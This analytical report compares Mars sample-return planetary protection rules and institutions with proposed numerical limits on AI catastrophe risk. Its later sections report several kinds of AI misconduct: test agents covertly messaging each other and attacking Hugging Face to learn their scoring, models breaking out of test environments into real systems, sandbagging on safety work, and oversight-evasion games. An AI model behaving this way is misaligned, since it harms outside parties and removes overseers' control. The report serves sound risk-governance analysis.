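In 2007, ESA's Council adopted a planetary protection policy based on COSPAR's. According to Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, it covers every mission beyond Earth orbit in which ESA takes part, even as a junior partner. The one-in-a-million limit applies to fewer missions because it is in the ECSS standard, not the policy. When another agency or a company leads a mission, ESA only has to make sure that the leader's requirements are consistent with COSPAR's policy, even if they differ from ESA's own technical requirements. COSPAR gives no release probability for Mars samples, so ESA could supply hardware for an American or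 commercial sample return whose leader had never accepted the one-in-a-million limit.

### ESA's panel and its board

Three ESA officials jointly approve a restricted Earth return: the planetary protection officer, the head of the independent safety office and the head of the quality department. The Planetary Protection Re-Entry Safety Review Panel advises them. Its members come from inside and outside ESA and include specialists in spacecraft reliability, re-entry, public health and microbiology.

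The panel checks whether the mission meets its requirements, including the release limit. It also judges whether the whole campaign's risk to public health and the biosphere is acceptable, so it can object to a mission that meets the limit. It reviewed the Earth Return Orbiter in 2023 and again in 2025, after NASA and ESA had reworked the campaign.

Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich want the panel to meet at four points at least. The table shows what a refusal at each point would have meant for the orbiter.

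| Review | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The orbiter stays on the ground, where engineers can still change it |
| Before the return from Mars | The samples stay at Mars |
| Before Earth entry | The orbiter flies past Earth with the samples on board |
| Before the release of the capsule | The orbiter has to steer away from Earth while still carrying the capsule |

Nobody could have called the capsule back after its release, because it had no engine. The last refusal would have been the riskiest to carry out, because the orbiter would already have been on course for Earth and safety would have depended on its avoidance manoeuvre. The review before leaving Mars looks like the best place for a real veto, since a spacecraft that stays at Mars can't hit Earth. But a veto then would have meant a large loss, after years of work and with the samples already on board.

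If a project fails to meet a requirement, ESA sets up a second body, the re-entry safety review board. The panel recommends whether to accept the failure, and the board can confirm the recommendation or give different instructions. Projects can also ask for a waiver, and the same three officials decide whether to grant it.

So a calculated release probability of two in a million would not automatically have ended the mission. The project would have had to ask for an exception, explain itself to the panel and persuade the board. The limit is less absolute than its wording suggests, but it is still useful because a team can't quietly accept a higher risk, and the panel's reports go to everyone with a stake in the mission, up to ESA's director general and Council.

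The panel is independent of the project but not of ESA. The head of the safety office chairs it and is also one of the three approving officials. The planetary protection officer, another of the three, proposes its members and serves as its secretary. The panel has still shown some independence by ordering a second hazard analysis from outside engineers and prompting the 2025 review of the limit. But if ESA's leaders badly wanted a mission to fly, most of the people who could block it would be their own staff.

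ESA's control would also have weakened once the capsule was released. Its officials would still have had to approve removing unsterilised material from containment, but the samples would have been in a building NASA was responsible for.

### Who decides in the United States

NASA's planetary protection officer used to work in the science directorate, which runs the agency's planetary missions. In 2017 NASA moved the office to its safety organisation and made it a technical authority, which means it reports separately from the managers responsible for a mission's schedule and budget. The officer can therefore hold up a mission, but a dispute that lower officials can't settle goes to NASA's administrator, who can overrule the officer.

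Outside advice has been less regular. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) found that a formal, independent advisory process had helped NASA's policy in the past. It also recommended an agency-wide plan for the policy problems that sample return and human missions were creating.

A Mars sample return would also need environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects and publish the results. Under NASA's regulations, managing samples from a restricted Earth return, including their recovery, transport and curation, normally requires a full environmental impact statement. The regulations let NASA use its "expert judgment" to decide whether an effect is significant.

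NEPA lets the public comment and sue, but it doesn't stop an agency from doing something dangerous once the agency has studied the danger properly. A court can send a poor study back to the agency, but since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to defer heavily to agencies on what a study should contain.

NASA also now has more control over its own environmental review rules. NASA Watch's *NEPA at NASA* reports that in 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew the regulations that had bound all federal agencies. NASA issued an interim replacement that took effect immediately on 1 July 2026, and asked for comments afterwards.

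TechFreedom, an advocacy group that favours "permissionless innovation" in space over the precautionary principle, objected to this order of events. TechFreedom's lawyer James Dunstan argues in *NASA should seek public comment on implementing NEPA* (2026) that the rule affects private companies and that NASA should start again with a proposal. The group also questions whether NEPA applies to activities in outer space. That argument would matter less for Mars samples than for most missions, because the recovery, transport and curation in NASA's rule all happen on Earth.

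Other parts of the government also have a say. The Air Force runs the Utah range where the capsule would have landed. The health and agriculture departments control imports of germs that threaten people, livestock or crops. Both had seats on the committee that oversaw the Apollo quarantine.

The White House can intervene in experiments that might have large-scale effects under a presidential directive. President Kennedy issued the first version, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), to the heads of nine departments and agencies, including NASA, Defense and Agriculture. President Carter replaced it in 1977 with PD/NSC-25, which requires agencies to tell the president's science adviser about any experiment that might have major and lasting effects on the environment, early enough for the White House to change, postpone or cancel it. Agencies must also report experiments that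 could reasonably be expected to raise fears of such effects, even if they are sure the fears are unfounded.

A Mars sample return fits that description well. Most experts expect no harm, but the public still worries, and under the directive NASA does not decide whether that worry matters. The directive sets no acceptable probability, so a president could approve or refuse a mission whether or not it met the one-in-a-million limit.

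So far, only funders have stopped a Mars sample return. Congress ended the American programme and ESA's member states asked to cancel the orbiter, both without a finding that the mission was unsafe.

### China and private missions

China's Tianwen-3, which may return the first samples, isn't subject to any of these procedures or to the European limit. Its planners have said they will follow COSPAR's policy, which would classify it as a restricted Earth return. But COSPAR has no inspectors and cannot withhold permission, so China will decide whether the mission has broken the chain of contact with Mars.

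The difference could matter because Tianwen-3 is due to drill up to two metres deep. ESF's reassuring view of the NASA–ESA samples rested partly on the lack of a deep drill, so it doesn't apply to the Chinese ones. Chinese engineers may well build better containment than anyone else has planned, but other countries have no right to check.

Private missions raise a similar problem. The Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. NASA's rules cover its own missions and those with NASA as a partner, so they wouldn't cover a company that paid for its own trip to Mars. An American company would still need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to bring a capsule back to Earth. The agency can refuse one to protect public health or to meet the country's treaty obligations. But it mainly has experience with rockets and falling debris,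 and would probably have to rely on NASA and the health agencies to judge the risk from a container of Martian rock.

### Harm to countries that had no say

A country that feared a returning capsule could do very little to stop it. Article IX of the treaty provides for consultations when one state's plans might interfere with another's activities in space, so it would be of little help to a country worried about its farms. ESA's panel has to draw up a plan for notifying and consulting national and international bodies, and ESA keeps its member states informed as the reviews go on, but most of the world's people live outside those states. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich also recommend public sessions where people can express their fears, though these would not give them a vote.

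The law offers more after damage occurs than before. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. States that launch an object together are each liable for the whole amount. China, the United States and most European countries are parties, and ESA has accepted the convention's terms.

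The Liability Convention is much better suited to damage from a falling satellite than from an escaped organism. It covers death, injury, damage to health and damage to property, so a farmer's dead cattle would count, but the loss of wild species that nobody owns probably would not. A claimant would also have to show that the harm was caused by a "space object", which the convention defines to include the parts of a spacecraft and its launch vehicle, without mentioning material collected elsewhere. If a microbe escaped from a cracked capsule, a lawyer could argue that the capsule caused the harm. That would be harder to argue if the microbe escaped from a laboratory years later.

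Enforcement is also weak. If the states can't agree, either can ask for a claims commission, but its award is binding only if both have accepted that in advance. Canada made the best-known claim after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris across its north in 1978. It asked for about six million Canadian dollars and settled for three million. In that case, everyone knew whose satellite it was and could find the pieces.

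Liability could still make governments more careful about moderate accidents, such as a local outbreak among livestock, but it does almost nothing about the worst case. No state could pay for a global ecological disaster, and the courts and treasuries involved might be unable to settle claims. Any protection against harm on that scale has to come from the decisions made before the capsule is released, and most countries have no part in those decisions.

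### The forward limit changes in 2026

Two decisions in September 2026 show how quickly a planetary protection limit can change. Both concern forward contamination, and neither affects the one-in-a-million limit for samples returned to Earth.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to return at once to a limit of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per mission on the chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. Cowing (2026) reprints the order in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. The limit is a baseline while NASA's planetary protection officer reviews the agency's requirements for every body it explores, with recommendations due this month. Missions actively looking for life keep their existing rules.

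Isaacman's main reason is that the old policies "were designed in a different era". He wants to replace detailed rules about how many microbes a spacecraft may carry with models of how microbes escape, travel and die, using decades of new data. He expects this to let NASA explore faster, do more science and prepare to send people, who can't be sterilised, to Mars.

He writes that COSPAR chose 10⁻⁴ in the 1960s "simply based on the limits of dry-heat sterilization technology available at the time", not on how much contamination Mars could tolerate. COSPAR then set a period of biological exploration, during which the controls would apply, because it expected astronauts to follow the robots soon and find out whether Mars had life. No astronauts went, and over time the rules became stricter and the period grew to 50 years from launch.

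This argument for going back to 10⁻⁴ is odd because it gives no reason to think the number is right. It also isn't quite a return to the old limit. COSPAR's 1964 resolution applied the figure to the chance that a lander carried even one living organism. Isaacman's version counts only organisms that could survive and multiply at the destination, so it is much easier to meet with the same spacecraft. The 1964 limit, like the Mars release limit, didn't require an estimate of what would happen after arrival.

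Isaacman also writes in the order that the objective is "to further reduce this threshold", which is ambiguous. Literally, this means a smaller permitted probability, and so a stricter rule, but everything else in the order suggests lighter requirements.

On 29 September, after a year of consultation, COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection endorsed a second way for Mars missions to comply, as Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*. A mission could either follow the existing detailed rules or use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that its chance of contaminating Mars over 50 years was no more than 10⁻⁴. COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve the change.

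Whether this loosens the rules depends on the models. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 bacterial spores. To meet the limit of one in 10,000, the average chance that a spore leaves the spacecraft, reaches somewhere habitable and multiplies must be below about one in three billion. If modellers put the chance of a spore getting there at one in a million and the chance of it growing there at one in 100,000, the mission passes, with a probability of about three in a million. If they put the chance of growth at one in 1,000, the probability is three in 10,000 and the mission fails. In the Phobos dispute, careful teams differed by more than a factor of 100 on a single input.

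There is still a good case for the models. A spore count alone doesn't show whether the spores could live on Mars, and biologists can test Earth microbes under Martian conditions, though they can't test unknown Martian microbes under Earth conditions. But a modelled probability is harder to check than a spore count, because an inspector has to go through the whole model instead of taking a swab. A project team that can choose between the two routes will also tend to pick whichever is easier for its own design. Mistakes would be hard to undo, because a microbe that established itself on Mars could permanently confuse the search for life there.

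NASA has asked a group of outside specialists, the M-FORCE team, to supply better inputs. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, by Cowing (2026), reports that the team was to spend September to November reassessing the chances that microbes would be released, survive and grow on Mars. It was also to review whether the cleaning methods inherited from the Viking landers of the 1970s still make sense. Its work covers orbiters and landers that are not looking for life.

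The M-FORCE tiger team's eight outside members include microbiologists, a planetary scientist and a law professor, according to Cowing (2026) in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*. Giuseppe Cataldo, who worked on the containment strategy for Mars samples, is on the NASA committee that guides them. As of late October, the team was due to give Isaacman its findings within weeks, and NASA had promised to publish them once they were approved. Isaacman had set the interim limit a month earlier, before he had the team's findings.

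The same could happen to the rules for returning samples. Isaacman's review covers NASA's "planetary protection requirements" in general, although all his reasons concern forward contamination. NASA's (2026) slides for COSPAR's panel in January list frameworks for both forward and backward contamination among the tools the agency is working on. Anderson reports that the team starting work in January on how to retrieve Perseverance's samples will also look at what the mission should be required to do. NASA has never bound itself to a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a release, so it could settle on a different figure, or none, without repealing anything.

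## What numerical limits on catastrophe have been proposed for AI?

NASA already had a numerical contamination limit, so its administrator could change it with a single order. AI has no agreed limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but a few people have proposed figures. The clearest come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

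### Russell's ceiling on extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), Russell says that if people tolerate a meltdown risk of one in ten million per year, the limit on extinction risk must be 10 to 100 times lower, at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. He didn't say whether the extinction figure was also per year, but the comparison only makes sense if it is.

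In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, he said that the risk people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This time he compared that figure with the background risk from asteroids.

The argument from meltdowns is shaky. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit on damage to a reactor's core of one in 10,000 per year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's starting figure. With that limit, the same reasoning would allow a chance of extinction of up to one in 100,000 per year. It's also unclear why the limit for extinction should be only ten to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, since extinction would kill a million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 8,000.

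The asteroid comparison holds up better. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, so one in 100 million per year is about right for the natural risk. Still, an AI industry at Russell's limit would add roughly the same risk again.

Over a century, Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million per year adds up to one in a million, the same number as the Mars limit. But the Mars limit is on the chance that a speck of dust escapes, not the chance that everyone dies. With eight billion people alive, Russell's ceiling would allow 80 expected deaths a year. He doesn't say whether it applies to each AI system or to all of them together.

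Current risk estimates are far above Russell's looser limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. That is about 1% per year, a million times the limit. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The lower multiple, 100,000, would fit a 10% risk spread over a century.

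Not all the estimates are about extinction. Axios quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the danger of superintelligent AI before they build it. He co-wrote the paper by Engels and colleagues, which defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that such an AI escapes human control. The paper treats the constant as a quantity to estimate and doesn't say what value would be acceptable. Tegmark told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025) that if several companies agreed on a value, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

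The paper studies "scalable oversight", in which people use a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger, untrusted one. The team had language models play four games in which one model, the Houdini, tried to get past another, the Guard. In one game, the Houdini hid a flaw in a program and the Guard tried to spot it. In another, the Houdini role-played an escape from a fictional AI company.

The team rated the models' skill on the Elo scale used in chess, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for a debate game, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape. Even the debate result is little better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

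Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rates in two of the games, but the games are weak evidence about real AI systems. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that the models were deceptive because they were instructed to be.

The unit matters too. The Compton constant, *p*, covers a single attempt at oversight. If people rely on *n* such attempts, and any failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control is

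(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in a million. With one attempt a year, the chance of having lost control would reach 50% after about 690,000 years. With 1,000 attempts a year, it would reach 50% after about 690 years, and the yearly risk would be one in 1,000, or 100,000 times Russell's ceiling. A limit on the Compton constant would therefore cap the total risk only if the number of attempts were also limited.

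### Did the bomb-makers have a limit?

The constant is named after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. Robert Oppenheimer had warned him that a bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to which Compton said he would stop the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

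This story probably isn't true, though it would be a striking precedent for applying a numerical limit on the end of the world to a real decision. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later wrote that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". The physicists had calculated that, at any temperature, burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

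Some retellings also change the number. The Guardian and *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, in Scientific American, give it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

The physicists had an argument, with a margin for error, that the disaster could not happen. Such an argument is better than a small probability, though it still depends on the physics being right. Nobody has a comparable argument about superintelligent AI.

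### Borrowing from aircraft and reactors

Many writers on AI risk point to limits in older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collected several, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the same ones to show what AI lacks. The table lists these limits beside the figures above.

| Source of the figure | Event | Unit | Figure |
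|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, interview | Human extinction | Per year (implied) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Russell, testimony | Human extinction | Per year | About 10⁻⁸ |
| Compton, according to Buck | A bomb vaporises the Earth | For the project | About 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tegmark | Superintelligent AI escapes control | Per attempt at oversight | No limit proposed |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |
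| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | Per year | 10⁻⁴ |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Per plant per year | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| Mars sample return | Release of one or more particles | Per mission over 100 years | 10⁻⁶ |

Copying one of these numbers without regard to its unit could allow frequent catastrophes. Suppose a regulator allowed each running copy of an AI model a one in a billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, as for aircraft. If a million copies ran all year and their failures were independent, the expected number of catastrophes would be about nine a year.

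Much of this literature borrows the method without proposing a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 set of proposals, draws on aviation, nuclear power, medicine and chemical manufacturing, and finds that no single approach fits every industry. It suggests that subjective probabilities could help where experts disagree about how likely something is.

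*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies' safety frameworks fail to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?", which nuclear engineers faced decades ago. It distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A limit on AI catastrophe would have to address societal risk, where precedents agree least. Koessler and colleagues report that limits on the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

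### Does "no acceptable chance" mean zero?

Some people reject the idea that any probability of extinction is acceptable. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes closest to a limit of literally zero, since "could" covers any chance. But the magazine also objects to giving "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, and lowering the probability of extinction wouldn't address that objection.

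Russell sounds just as absolute when he compares superintelligent AI to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands. He told Whitworth that people can't get on "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". He gave his figure of one in 100 million in the same interview, so by "absolutely sure" he evidently means a very small chance of failure. In Buck's account, Compton similarly says that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending humanity, but then accepts a chance of just under three in a million.

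In October 2025 Russell and hundreds of others signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until developers could build it safely. The letter leaves people to decide later what counts as safe, so it doesn't demand zero risk either. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban. One advantage of a ban is that nobody needs to estimate a probability to apply it, just as with a decision to leave the rocks on Mars. A ban on AI would be harder to maintain than that decision, though, because a company or government could break it.

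One reason literal zero keeps coming up is that safety engineers usually judge a risk by combining its probability with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a one in a trillion chance would be as unacceptable as a one in ten chance. No project could pass such a test. The Mars rule avoids this problem by leaving severity out of the calculation.

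Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the more basic objection that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is. "AI" covers too many things, and it's not obvious what would be "similarly bad" to extinction. This is a fair objection to most existing estimates. Engineers on a Mars mission know that they have to contain particles of 0.01 μm or larger, while "escapes human control" could mean anything from a program copying itself to another computer to the permanent end of human government.

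### Should a number be binding?

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished "risk thresholds", which cap the likelihood of a given harm, from "capability thresholds", which describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop.

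Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they deal with harm directly, whereas a capability might be harmless, or dangerous only if criminals can access the model. Measuring risks in a common unit would also let companies spend their safety budgets where the danger is greatest. And a company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

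The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Developers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology.

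A binding limit would also reward companies for producing low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to judge each stage of a scenario, such as a biological attack, so that no one person can bias the overall estimate. That would help against deliberate bias, but not against a mistake that all the experts shared about how an attack would unfold.

Someone would also have to decide how much risk is worth taking. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide.

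One proposal is that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them. A company would choose a limit on harm, work out which capabilities could cause harm beyond that limit, and test its models for them. ESA's engineers used the Mars limit in a similar way, to find where the orbiter needed backups.

Any such limit would need to state whether it covers each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. The two rules are about equally strict, since the three separate limits add up to 90 in a million. Similarly, an AI rule that allowed a risk of one in a million each for engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow about three in a million overall.

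Since then, companies have adopted capability thresholds more readily than the limits on harm that were meant to justify them. Ziosi and colleagues find that this makes safeguards hard to calibrate, because the safeguards are no longer tied to a particular accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a common test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because regulators can't enforce them consistently without a number.

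Ziosi and colleagues also worry about "marginal risk", the extra risk from a new model compared with a baseline. If the baseline is the previous model or a competitor's, total risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. Ten releases that each added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster would together add one percentage point, though each increase might look negligible.

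The caution of 2024 about binding limits still seems right, because a company could meet one by choosing convenient assumptions. But waiting for better estimates also has a drawback, because companies that never have to state a probability have little reason to get better at estimating one.

### What the rules contain in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as possibly posing "systemic risk". Its code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each such risk, including loss of control. The code sets no maximum probability. Developers can give the estimate in words, and they propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, based mainly on model capabilities.

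California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect the same month, uses computing power as the criterion for which models need extra safety measures, and has no limit on the probability of catastrophe either.

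At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures, and their frameworks have mostly used capabilities. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but set no maximum probability for it.

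*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for how well it had set a risk tolerance. The company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is met if an AI would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. The reviewers wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

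Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and companies signed in November 2026, sets no common risk limits.

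## Could a near-zero release limit be written for AI?

Most of the numerical limits proposed for AI apply to catastrophe itself, whereas the Mars rule limits an earlier event. Comparisons between AI and planetary protection are hard to find, so the limit drafted here is a new attempt to apply the Mars approach to AI and does not come from any regulator's or company's proposal.

### Three events to choose from

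An AI limit should apply to an event that, like the escape of a particle, has an exact definition and comes before any harm. Preferably, the event should also be rare.

One event such a limit could cover is a model's weights leaving its developer's control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The event is almost as definite as a particle crossing a seal, and as hard to reverse, but it is easy to miss because copying a file leaves the original in place. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked an older model belonging to the French company Mistral. Both leaks were discovered because the weights appeared in public, but a government that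 stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A catastrophe can also happen without the weights leaving the developer's computers. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) can do damage elsewhere while running on those computers. That suggests a second candidate, an agent acting outside the environment its developer has authorised.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and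 Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They think the agents were probably trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

An AI system that took control away from people would almost certainly exceed its authority at some point, so exceeding authority comes before most imagined catastrophes of that kind, but not all. A model could do subtly poor work on safety research without leaving its assigned task, a danger that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as "diffuse sandbagging". People might also give an AI so much authority that it never had to exceed it, or use an obedient model to do harm themselves.

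The third candidate is the public deployment of a model above a stated capability. Companies announce deployments, so everyone can see them. But a company decides whether to deploy, so limiting the probability of deployment makes little sense. Deployment is more like taking a Martian sample out of the laboratory, which requires permission.

One can put a probability on a company mistakenly judging a model to be below the line and deploying it. Capability thresholds are vague enough for this to be a real worry. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

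A release of this kind can also happen before a model is deployed. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the Hugging Face investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to a named model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model involved was an internal OpenAI model.

| Candidate event | Can people observe it? | Must it come before a catastrophe? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leave the developer | Yes if someone publishes them, perhaps not if someone steals them | No | Yes, by leak and by deliberate publication |
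| Agent acts outside its authorised environment | Partly, and often late | For most loss-of-control scenarios, but not for misuse | Yes, repeatedly in 2026 |
| Public deployment above a stated capability | Yes, but people may dispute the capability | No | Depends on where the line is |

### How often do agents leave their environment?

The second candidate is the closest to the start of a loss of control, but developers would already have broken any near-zero limit on it. The July attack is one example, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced another. In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.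 The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which Anthropic found four other incidents where its models had broken into outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, which had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them on the open internet.

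These cases give wildly different rates, depending on what one divides by.

| Source of the count | Escapes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| OpenAI's July tests | About 1,200 agents | Tens of thousands of agents | A few in 100 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

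The last figure looks almost like a near-zero rate mostly because Anthropic included so many harmless transcripts. Many came from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A spacecraft engineer would similarly learn little about a seal by counting the days it spent on a shelf. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which an agent had both a way out and something to gain from taking it, and nobody has published that number.

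The counts can also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the company found them only while preparing material for METR. The attack on Hugging Face seemed at first to involve one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

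Even six incidents a year, the number described above, would be six million times a limit of one in a million per year. A limit that far below current rates would effectively ban testing agents. Most of these incidents were also far from catastrophic, so the limit needs to cover a more narrowly defined event.

### A draft limit

The three candidates work better in combination. The event to be limited could be *a copy of a model above a stated capability running where its developer cannot shut it down*. The capability level would determine which models count, and the event would happen mainly through escaped weights. Smaller escapes by agents would be warnings that the developer has to report and investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed a related danger, which METR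 calls "rogue deployment".

This definition applies regardless of who made the copy or what it is doing, much as the Mars rule applies whether or not a particle is alive. One awkward consequence is that the limit would ban developers from openly publishing the weights of any model above the chosen capability, because publication would make a release certain. The limit also would not cover people who misuse a model through the developer's own service, or a model that does its damage before anyone tries to shut it down. Those routes to catastrophe would need other rules.

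For the probability, suppose a regulator allowed one in a million per year for all developers together. The period has to be short because developers replace their models within months, whereas a Martian rock stays the same for a century. If one in 100 releases led to human extinction, the yearly chance of extinction by this route would be

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

which is Russell's looser ceiling. The one in 100 is only an illustration.

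The regulator would then have to divide the allowance, which NASA and ESA never clearly did. There are at least four ways for a release to happen: an outsider steals the weights, an employee leaks them, someone exposes them by accident, or the model copies itself out. With ten developers and equal shares, each path at each company would get

10⁻⁶ / (10 × 4) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 40 million per year. An eleventh developer would either reduce everyone else's share or raise the total, so somebody would need the authority to refuse newcomers.

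No track record could support such a figure for AI. By the rule of three, showing it for one path would take about 120 million developer-years without a release. Ten developers with five years each and no release would have 50 developer-years, enough to rule out a rate above about 6% per year. Mars sample return has no track record either. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) points out that no sample return mission has yet flown in the restricted category. But ESA could rely on orbital physics for part of its case.

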